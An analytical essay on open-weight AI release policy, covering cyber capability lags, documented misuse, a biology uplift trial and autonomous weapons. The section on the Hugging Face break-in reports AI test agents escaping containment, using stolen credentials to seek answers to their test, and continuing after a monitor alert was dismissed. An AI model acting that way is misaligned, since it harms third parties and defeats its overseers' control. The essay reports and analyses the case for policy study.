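The rates are guesses. The lag between hosted and open-weight models is measurable, but it differs from the time a group needs to obtain a model, get it working and carry out an attack or a repair. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including both groups' waiting times and the harm done by people who would attack only if a model were freely available.

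The guess that matters most is the penalty for a catastrophe. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights carry a one-time penalty of 0.38 for irreversible losses, and controlled access carries none. Raising the penalty to about 0.73 makes controlled access as good as safeguarded release, and roughly tripling the baseline value makes controlled access better than the defender-first window too. Even the widest ranges stop at 0.90. Someone who believes that a release could lead to an engineered pandemic would use a far higher number, which would make controlled access the best option almost regardless of who finds substitutes first. The calculation is therefore more informative about hacking, where victims can usually recover, than about biological weapons.

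### The developer's interest and the public's

Developers also have their own reasons for choosing among these policies. Commey describes a private developer as maximising its profit minus the part of the harm it bears. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and usage data even if it gives the public no extra security, so a developer may restrict a model longer than is good for society. It may also publish too readily if other people bear the harm from misuse, for example to undercut a competitor's product or set an industry standard.

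Landolt and colleagues expect developers to make defender-first windows too short because waiting costs them money. This is compatible with Commey's concern, because a developer can earn money from hosted access while it withholds the weights, but not while it keeps the model from ordinary customers altogether.

Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had not released models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It planned a general release once it had developed such safeguards. This reasoning may well be correct, but Anthropic makes its money from hosted access, so its word is weak evidence that keeping the weights private is best for everyone else.

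To make such claims easier to check, Commey proposes that a developer that says it is buying time name the groups it expects to delay, list their substitutes, and state what protection defenders will have in place and by when. A defender-first window would end based on milestones such as tested patches, and the decision would be reconsidered if a new foreign model appeared or the cost of running one fell sharply.

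## Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity and biology

Supporters of open weights often claim that giving everyone access to a capable model helps defenders more than attackers. Technology companies and investors made a similar argument in NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). They write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that open models let many teams look for flaws and fix them. They also warn against relying on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Their argument implies that defenders gain more than attackers, but they don't compare the two.

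Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a company statement. He agreed with much of the letter but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

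Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. Both could also be right, because the letter's security argument is mostly about software and Amodei's counterexample is about biological viruses.

Even for software, the letter's argument has a gap, because defenders may need strong models without needing published weights. Anthropic and Mozilla used the hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But Mozilla is a well-known organisation that a provider would naturally choose to help, and open weights matter more to defenders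 that no provider selects. Commey notes that extra maintainers cover code, languages and countries that more copies of one defensive team would not reach.

### How far open models lag at hacking

Defenders who use the best hosted models have a head start as long as open models remain worse at hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for hosted models that had performed about as well.

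AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded person who knows little about security, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other kind was a simulated network that the model had to break into and work through without help. The example AISI describes most fully is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

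| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network | Cost of one full network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models from 2025. That range describes GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network. The model it was compared with, Sonnet 4.5, was not among the best hosted models at hacking even when it came out.

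A full network run cost about $85 on either Opus model, roughly seventy times as much as on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek also got less far. Tasks that both models in each pair solved every time allow a fairer comparison. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

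A price of $85 would matter little to a gang hoping for a large ransom. It matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets, and to a volunteer who wants to check a project's code every week.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, though a determined attacker would, so it probably underestimated them slightly. When a model got stuck, the researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

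A bigger caveat is that GLM-5.2 had only caught up with the hosted models of February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using different tests, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 and far below Mythos Preview. For building attacks, Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in late June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap.

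He was only slightly premature. In August, Z.ai reported that the next version, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which had appeared four months earlier. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai tested its own model and may have set up the test differently. Hosted models had also improved by then, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

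In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag again, using a single score for overall cyber ability. It puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that score, level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch tested a newer model in a different way, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's study. Both estimates suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch's average lag was four months. A defender with access to the best hosted models therefore has about half a year before anyone can download a similar one, and perhaps less for a particular skill.

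The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Counting a single success is reasonable when assessing what an attacker could do, since attackers can keep trying, though it would be a generous way to assess a product.

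### Finding flaws and fixing them

Open models seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, though GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench. In June, two security companies had already found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

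This order helps defenders for a while. They have to find and repair a flaw, while attackers have to find it and then build an exploit. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a gain for defence and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. In a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

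But a repair can also help attackers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix once its developers publish it, possibly before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would require only one click from the victim. AI-assisted repairs like Mozilla's therefore protect users only if they get the updates before someone turns the fixes into attacks.

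A hosted model could presumably do the same work, but its provider could refuse the request or close the user's account. With GLM-5.3, only faster updates would help. Browsers can update themselves within days, while hospital equipment and factory controls may go unpatched for years. Broad access to a good hacking model could therefore make browsers safer but hospitals less safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

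The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's, and the attack was an accident. Both sides of the debate can cite the case as support.

While measuring how well its models could hack, OpenAI turned off some of their safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test and found its users' login credentials exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An unreleased research model did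 most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, but did not know which model was behind it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models refused to help analyse the attack, so it used GLM-5.2 and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves before they need one.

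This is an unusually clear example for supporters of open weights. The attacking agents were under no usage policy, while the victim's hosted tools refused its requests. The letter's signatories, who include Hugging Face, say defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but in this case a weaker one was enough. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best hosted models, yet it could reconstruct what a much stronger hacker had done. That supports publishing moderately capable models more than publishing the strongest ones.

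Supporters of restriction can point out that the attackers, OpenAI's agents, ran without the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its products, and that anyone with a copy of open weights can run a model the same way. If a model this capable were public, people could carry out such attacks on purpose, and no company could switch it off. OpenAI could switch off its research model and had stopped all use of it by July 25, but it was slow to act. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same test programme on June 27, and the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.

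The attacking models were OpenAI's own and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the case is not evidence that criminals misuse open weights. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the attack after the company had spotted it, but did not keep the intruders out. Providers could fix the refusals without anyone publishing weights, for example by giving approved investigators a version with fewer filters. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

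### Documented misuse in 2026

There is some record of open models helping attackers, but it is hard to connect the harm to the open weights.

The most detailed account comes from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. The evidence is unusually good because the agent accidentally put the hacker's entire working folder on the public internet, including logs of its sessions. The logs show DeepSeek choosing which products to attack, downloading published attack code, finding systems to try it on and giving up on unpromising ones. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes.

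None of the AI's own attacks in these logs succeeded, because the targets required a login or lacked a setting that the attack code needed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Poireault (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that Andy Piazza of Unit 42 considers the trend more important than the results. His view is reasonable, though his employer sells protection against such attacks.

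The logs prove that someone used DeepSeek to attack real systems, but not that open weights made the attacks possible. The hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could have monitored the activity and stopped it. OpenAI refused requests from an account it linked to the campaign, and later disabled the account. Unit 42 infers that the hacker chose the provider with the fewest controls. Open weights would have mattered more if DeepSeek had also acted, since the hacker could then have moved to another company that hosts the same model.

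Evidence about states is weaker. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but said that DeepSeek's were popular because they perform well and are easy to customise. Easy customisation is an advantage of open weights, but the groups might have increased their attacks anyway, and a Chinese state group would probably have access to a Chinese model even if its developer had never published it.

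In November, Unit 42 described attackers who used Cairn, another open-source agent program, to break into semiconductor, defence and civic organisations without human guidance. This is more serious than the Zhuhai case because the break-ins worked. Although Cairn is open source, programs like it can use hosted models as well as open ones, so the attackers may not have depended on open weights.

Researchers are also more likely to find out about misuse of hosted models than of open ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude against 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) attributes the discovery to Anthropic's monitoring of its own platform. The Zhuhai hacker was discovered only because of a blunder, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse of open models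 is rare.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Amodei's argument about biology depends partly on whether a model can help someone do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

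The participants tried to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything. A larger share of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but that could also be chance. The group with models got further than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

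After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

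Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the trial easier than reality. But they could work only during fixed sessions and could not ask anyone for help, which may have made it harder. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. It has little bearing on trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

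### Newer models and open ones

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for later models. Participants failed partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials during DNA assembly. A better model could correct this, and the researchers point to newer specialised systems that make fewer such errors. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching, and improving a model's written answers would help less with that skill.

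Better test scores are therefore an uncertain guide to how much a model helps beginners. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that outperform experts with PhDs on some of its chemistry and biology tests. The models in the trial also did very well on biology tests, but beginners still gained little from using them.

Open models have probably passed the models used in the trial, at least in general ability. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. Since June 2026, anyone with the hardware has been able to download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. The trial can't rule out that such a model would help beginners more than the ones they used.

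CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. It answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how willing the model is to answer, not how useful its answers are. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and reported that it refused none of the hazardous ones (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. Like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, these tests measure what a model writes, and the trial with beginners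 shows that this can differ greatly from results in a laboratory.

The evidence doesn't confirm that models can already help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Amodei's point about defence is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the latest model can do. A software company can send a repair to every customer overnight, but even when scientists design a vaccine quickly, companies must test and manufacture it and health services must give it to billions of people. A better model can speed up only some of that work.

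The defenders also differ between the two fields. Publishing weights can give a model to volunteers and small companies who defend software and whom a hosted programme would miss. Vaccines and treatments come mostly from universities, drug companies and public laboratories. A provider can identify many of these organisations and give them supervised access, although laboratories in countries it won't serve would go without. Publishing a model that is dangerous in biology would therefore add fewer defenders than publishing one that is dangerous in cybersecurity. A single attacker could also do far more harm with the biology model.

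## Open models and lethal autonomous weapons

The main worry about lethal autonomous weapons is small models that anyone can already download, whereas in hacking and biology it is the strongest open-weight models. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Its software has to recognise objects in a camera image and steer towards them, which takes far less computing power than finding a flaw in a browser.

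Most military drones are not autonomous in this sense. Kreps (2021) explains in *Democratizing Harm* that a surveillance drone may fly its route by itself, but a person looks at what it has found and decides whether to attack. Some remotely operated weapons come close to autonomy. Israel apparently killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a robotic machine gun whose software recognised his face and corrected for the signal delay, but a distant operator still fired the shot. Officials also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons.

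A language model that advises planners, for example by summarising intelligence or comparing options, is further from an autonomous weapon because people decide what to attack. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that the US military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, but does not suggest that the model chose targets.

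It is unclear how often anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon. Kreps wrote in late 2021 that nobody had yet sent a fully autonomous drone against a target. A few months later, AI researcher Stuart Russell's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* pointed to the Kargu, a Turkish drone whose maker claimed an "autonomous hit" capability. The UN had reported its use in Libya in 2020, but that doesn't prove its autonomous mode was on. By November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but not yet on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

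### The parts that open release affects

An autonomous weapon needs software that perceives targets, a computer to run it on board, an airframe, a munition and some way of producing all this in the number wanted. Open release affects these parts very unequally:

| Part | What open release changes |
|---|---|
| Perception software | A great deal, since anyone can download vision models and fine-tune them |
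| Onboard computer | Little, though small models can run on cheaper chips |
| Airframe and flight control | Something, since good flight software is free, but cheap commercial drones matter more |
| Munition | Nothing |
| Production in quantity | Little |

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) report that Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program, in attack drones, and that ROS, an open software system for civilian robots, has a military offshoot. But they think the falling price of commercial drones was the main reason Ukrainian soldiers could improvise weapons.

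### Why small models may be good enough

Russell points out that commercial drones in 2022 already had software that let them fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person. He argues that once somebody adapts such software to kill, it will spread around the world and nobody will be able to stop it, so governments will be able to control only the hardware.

Russell doesn't think a few home-made autonomous weapons would differ much from a few piloted ones, which armed groups already use. Kreps cites a count of 440 drone attacks by such groups, all but seven of them in the Middle East and North Africa. In one of these attacks, in 2017, the Islamic State dropped an explosive on a residential complex in Iraq and injured three people. Russell expects that casualties in the worst attacks might rise from tens to hundreds, whether the drones are piloted or autonomous. Assassination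 could become a bigger problem, because an autonomous weapon has no radio link for defenders to jam or trace.

Russell worries most about how many weapons a small group could use at once. Each piloted drone needs its own pilot, so the group can use only a few at a time, but it could use as many autonomous weapons as it can get. He thinks swarms could eventually cause casualties in the tens of thousands or even the millions.

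*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) is more concerned with small attacks. Fishman used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups, and he discloses that his current company sells safety services to AI developers. He writes that weapons that pick their own targets are imprecise, that an expensive one may fail, and that destroying the wrong target has political and moral consequences. These drawbacks deter armies more than terrorists. A model that can make only crude distinctions between vehicles or people would be no use for most military targeting, but it might satisfy a group that attacks civilians anyway. Such models are free and run on simple devices, and no provider monitors their use. Fishman expects attacks of this kind within the next few years.

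This is a forecast, and he doesn't cite a case, but he does have a precedent for slow adoption. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and within three years the group and its associates were seriously adopting it.

### What follows for the publication of weights

If Fishman is right that small public models are good enough, releasing the next large model adds almost no risk of this kind of attack, because the groups he describes don't need it. Small drones also couldn't carry the hardware that a model like Kimi K3 needs. Fishman seems to accept that large models add little risk here, since he wants to restrict how people use models rather than how developers train them.

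The usual objection to the proliferation argument is that hardware is the real limit. This is right for a swarm, and Russell says much the same, but it is less convincing for a single attack. Righetti and Boulanin write that home-made mobile weapons are within reach of "any motivated individual or group", unlike nuclear or biological ones. That seems too strong, since explosives are hard to get and handling them gets people arrested or killed. But the 440 attacks show that organised groups can obtain and use them.

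The two arguments support different policies, and neither justifies keeping frontier weights closed. If adequate software is already widely available, governments should protect likely targets and prosecute people who prepare attacks. If these weapons become a mass danger only in large numbers, governments should watch for people buying or building drones in bulk.

### Autonomous guidance in Ukraine

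The war in Ukraine has produced the best evidence on what autonomous guidance adds, though mostly for the last part of a flight. Jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a small attack drone before the drone reaches its target. With autonomous guidance, the pilot can choose the target and let the software steer the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15% and 75%, an army would go from needing almost seven drones per hit to needing one or two.

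Bondar found that Ukrainian developers built AI guidance for drones by retraining publicly available models on data from the front. This fits the claim that small open models are useful in weapons, but a terrorist group would lack the battlefield data, which are secret. AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them out of nearly two million drones in all.

The hit rates are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial. They mostly describe drones whose targets a person had picked, so they are better evidence about resistance to jamming than about letting software decide whom to kill. Fishman doubts that simple open models could yet shift the Ukrainian front, where both sides hide and use countermeasures. This is compatible with Bondar's figures, because following a tank that a pilot has pointed out is much easier than finding a camouflaged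 one unaided. Fishman thinks the same models could be disastrous away from the front, because a civilian crowd isn't hiding.

### What stronger open models would add

Better perception would help a weapon cope with camouflage, poor light and decoys. It would also help groups that care whom they hit, and Fishman notes that many terrorist groups calibrate their violence carefully. But armies and well-equipped militias would gain the most, because groups content with crude targeting already have what they need.

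A large model could contribute more to preparing a drone's software than to controlling the drone in flight. Fishman observes that AI has enabled people who are not engineers to build software, and a group without a programmer could use a coding model to adapt and connect existing programs. This is the most plausible way for a frontier open-weight model to increase the danger. The provider of a hosted model might notice such a project and close the account, but nobody monitors a model that runs on the group's own machine. The added danger may be modest, though, because a hosted provider could also miss the project, since much of the work would look like an ordinary request for help with a survey drone, and because capable open coding models are already public.

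The third possibility is a general model for robots. Developers are training models that can work with many kinds of machines and sensors, and Righetti and Boulanin warn that these are becoming "misuse-ready", meaning that they could be adapted for harm with less engineering. A vision model supplies only one part of an autonomous weapon, but a good general robot model might supply perception, navigation and control together. A developer's decision about whether to publish such a model could still matter if it is made before someone else releases an equivalent.

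Righetti and Boulanin think roboticists are badly prepared for that decision. Nuclear and biological researchers work under rules about what they may study and publish, and preprint servers in biology screen papers for danger. Robotics has almost nothing comparable, and few students learn about the problem. They propose judging work by how mature it is, how widely its makers distribute it and how much skill someone would need to misuse it. Research on swarms would get more scrutiny than research on surgical robots, and a finished software package would get more than a theoretical paper.

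For the riskiest code, they suggest asking users to identify themselves and state their purpose, as companies that make synthetic DNA already do. They also want the field to agree on uses it won't support, although states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without settling that question. They would leave most robotics open and think indiscriminate closure would be very damaging. Their approach seems right for work that is still unpublished. Adding an identity check to Betaflight now would not keep it from drone makers, since all those who want a copy already have one.

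### States and the terms developers set

Armies already have airframes, munitions and factories, so software is a larger part of what they lack. They are also organising to use it. The United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to unify its drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Some AI developers have tried to limit such uses through their terms, and two disputes show how well this works.

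In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of Meta's early open-weight Llama models for military purposes. Meta's licence prohibited this, but the company couldn't see what the researchers were doing or take the model back. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used the news to argue for a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights.

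Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* objects that the Llama model dated from early 2023 and that China by then had many models that matched or beat American ones. The objection is stronger now that the best Chinese open-weight model is ahead of the best American one. Because Llama is a language model, the episode shows that armies use open weights but not that Llama helped build an autonomous weapon. American forces reportedly use Llama too. Righetti and Boulanin cite an Intercept article on a military chatbot built on Llama that was advertised with "worthless" advice on airstrikes.

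The second dispute concerned a hosted model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in summer 2025, and Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official complained to Axios that the military couldn't negotiate each use with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block some uses. The same official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

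In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the government would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He said this would bar companies that do business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while it looked for alternatives. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. A federal court later issued an injunction against the designation, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

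Semafor was unsure whether the military had ever wanted to use Claude for autonomous weapons. Its reporter called the affair a self-inflicted wound because Anthropic's main objection was that the technology wasn't ready, and because the company could have built its limits into the model. That criticism is partly fair, but Altman's description suggests why both sides might care about the form of a limit. A contractual limit that only restates government policy can disappear when the policy changes, and Anthropic wanted one that the government couldn't remove.

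Meta's terms had no practical effect on the Chinese researchers. The Pentagon fought Anthropic's terms because they did have an effect, but they could hold only while the Pentagon needed Claude and accepted its conditions. Rival companies were ready to supply a replacement, and a government can also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Use restrictions on a hosted model can therefore slow or embarrass a state, but they are a poor way to stop a determined one from building autonomous weapons.

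### What the June 2026 memorandum requires of vendors

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence AI. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system American personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the policy as a response to the government's fight with Anthropic.

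The memorandum does not mention refusals trained into a model. A vendor might argue that no one is disabling a model that has refused some tasks from the start, and an agency might answer that the vendor has still prevented the model's use.

It also directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source technology and to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Open weights suit the requirement because a ministry that holds its own copy keeps access even if the developer objects. A company could also satisfy it with a closed model by installing a copy that the company can't switch off. When the user is a criminal, the main safety advantage of hosting is that the developer can withdraw the model, but the US government doesn't want any vendor to have that power over its forces.

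The memorandum neither bans autonomous weapons nor orders their use. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable. It also told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. The government's own rules are therefore the most important limits on American weapons.

### A treaty

An international treaty could set limits that one government couldn't change alone. Talks have taken place for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

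A week-long conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

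The supporters could write a treaty outside the Convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the countries most likely to build these weapons could stay out. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce any ban, because the only difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the software.

Kreps doubts that regulation through an international body would do much to restrain armed groups, which don't belong to such bodies. Russell answers that groups can also buy weapons or receive them from states, as happened with the Kargu in Libya. Making home-made weapons difficult to build achieves little if manufacturers sell finished ones. A treaty would do more to limit that trade than to limit what people can download, but states have given themselves until 2028 to work out even a possible accord.

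### Controls on drones and their components

Russell wants every maker of civilian drones to check its customers, limit where the drones can fly and build in a hardware switch that can disable them. He also wants manufacturers to design remotely piloted weapons so that a software change can't easily make them autonomous, and intelligence services to look for people who are stockpiling parts or setting up assembly lines. He models these measures on the rules for nuclear material, which limit how much uranium a person may own, and on the checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

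Kreps also favours limits on where a drone can fly, but these limits are software, which users can replace. Righetti and Boulanin describe how the Islamic State used commercial drones with open-source programs to get around no-fly zones. Such limits will stop careless people and some opportunistic attackers, much as trained refusals do in an open-weight model.

Controls on quantity are more promising because they don't depend on the software. A terrorist cell that wants five drones can buy them like any hobbyist, and Russell sees no obvious way to prevent that. One that wants five thousand has to place large orders, rent space and employ people, all of which an investigator might notice. But the comparison with uranium is loose, because few people have an innocent use for uranium, while farmers, film crews and armies buy drones in large numbers. When one country at war buys nearly two million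 in a year, a diverted shipment of a few thousand is easy to miss.

### Criminal penalties and protection of likely targets

Fishman wants the US Congress to state that deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation counts as material support. People who use a model to select victims by a protected characteristic would face federal hate-crime charges. He would not increase the liability of the original models' developers.

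These changes would punish people who intend harm without restricting open release, and they might help prosecutors act before an attack. But someone would first have to discover the fine-tuning, which a person can do privately on one computer. Long sentences won't deter attackers who expect to die, and an American statute can't be enforced against a workshop in a country that won't cooperate. Fishman regards some attacks as inevitable, so he also wants likely targets to prepare.

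He recommends that they copy the simpler methods used in the war in Ukraine, including electronic countermeasures and discreet physical barriers. The US government is moving in this direction, and Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026) reports an October order to speed up the military's work. Some of the electronic methods will become less useful as weapons become autonomous, because jamming the link to a pilot doesn't stop a weapon that has no pilot. Ukraine adopted autonomous guidance largely for that reason. Barriers, and systems that detect and physically stop drones, can work with or without a pilot at the controls of the drone.

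Protection works whether the attacker's model is American, Chinese, stolen or home-made. But it is expensive, and governments can't defend every market and school, the soft targets Fishman expects terrorists to choose. The spending would still be useful if autonomous attacks are rarer than he thinks, because barriers and detectors also work against the piloted drones that armed groups use today.

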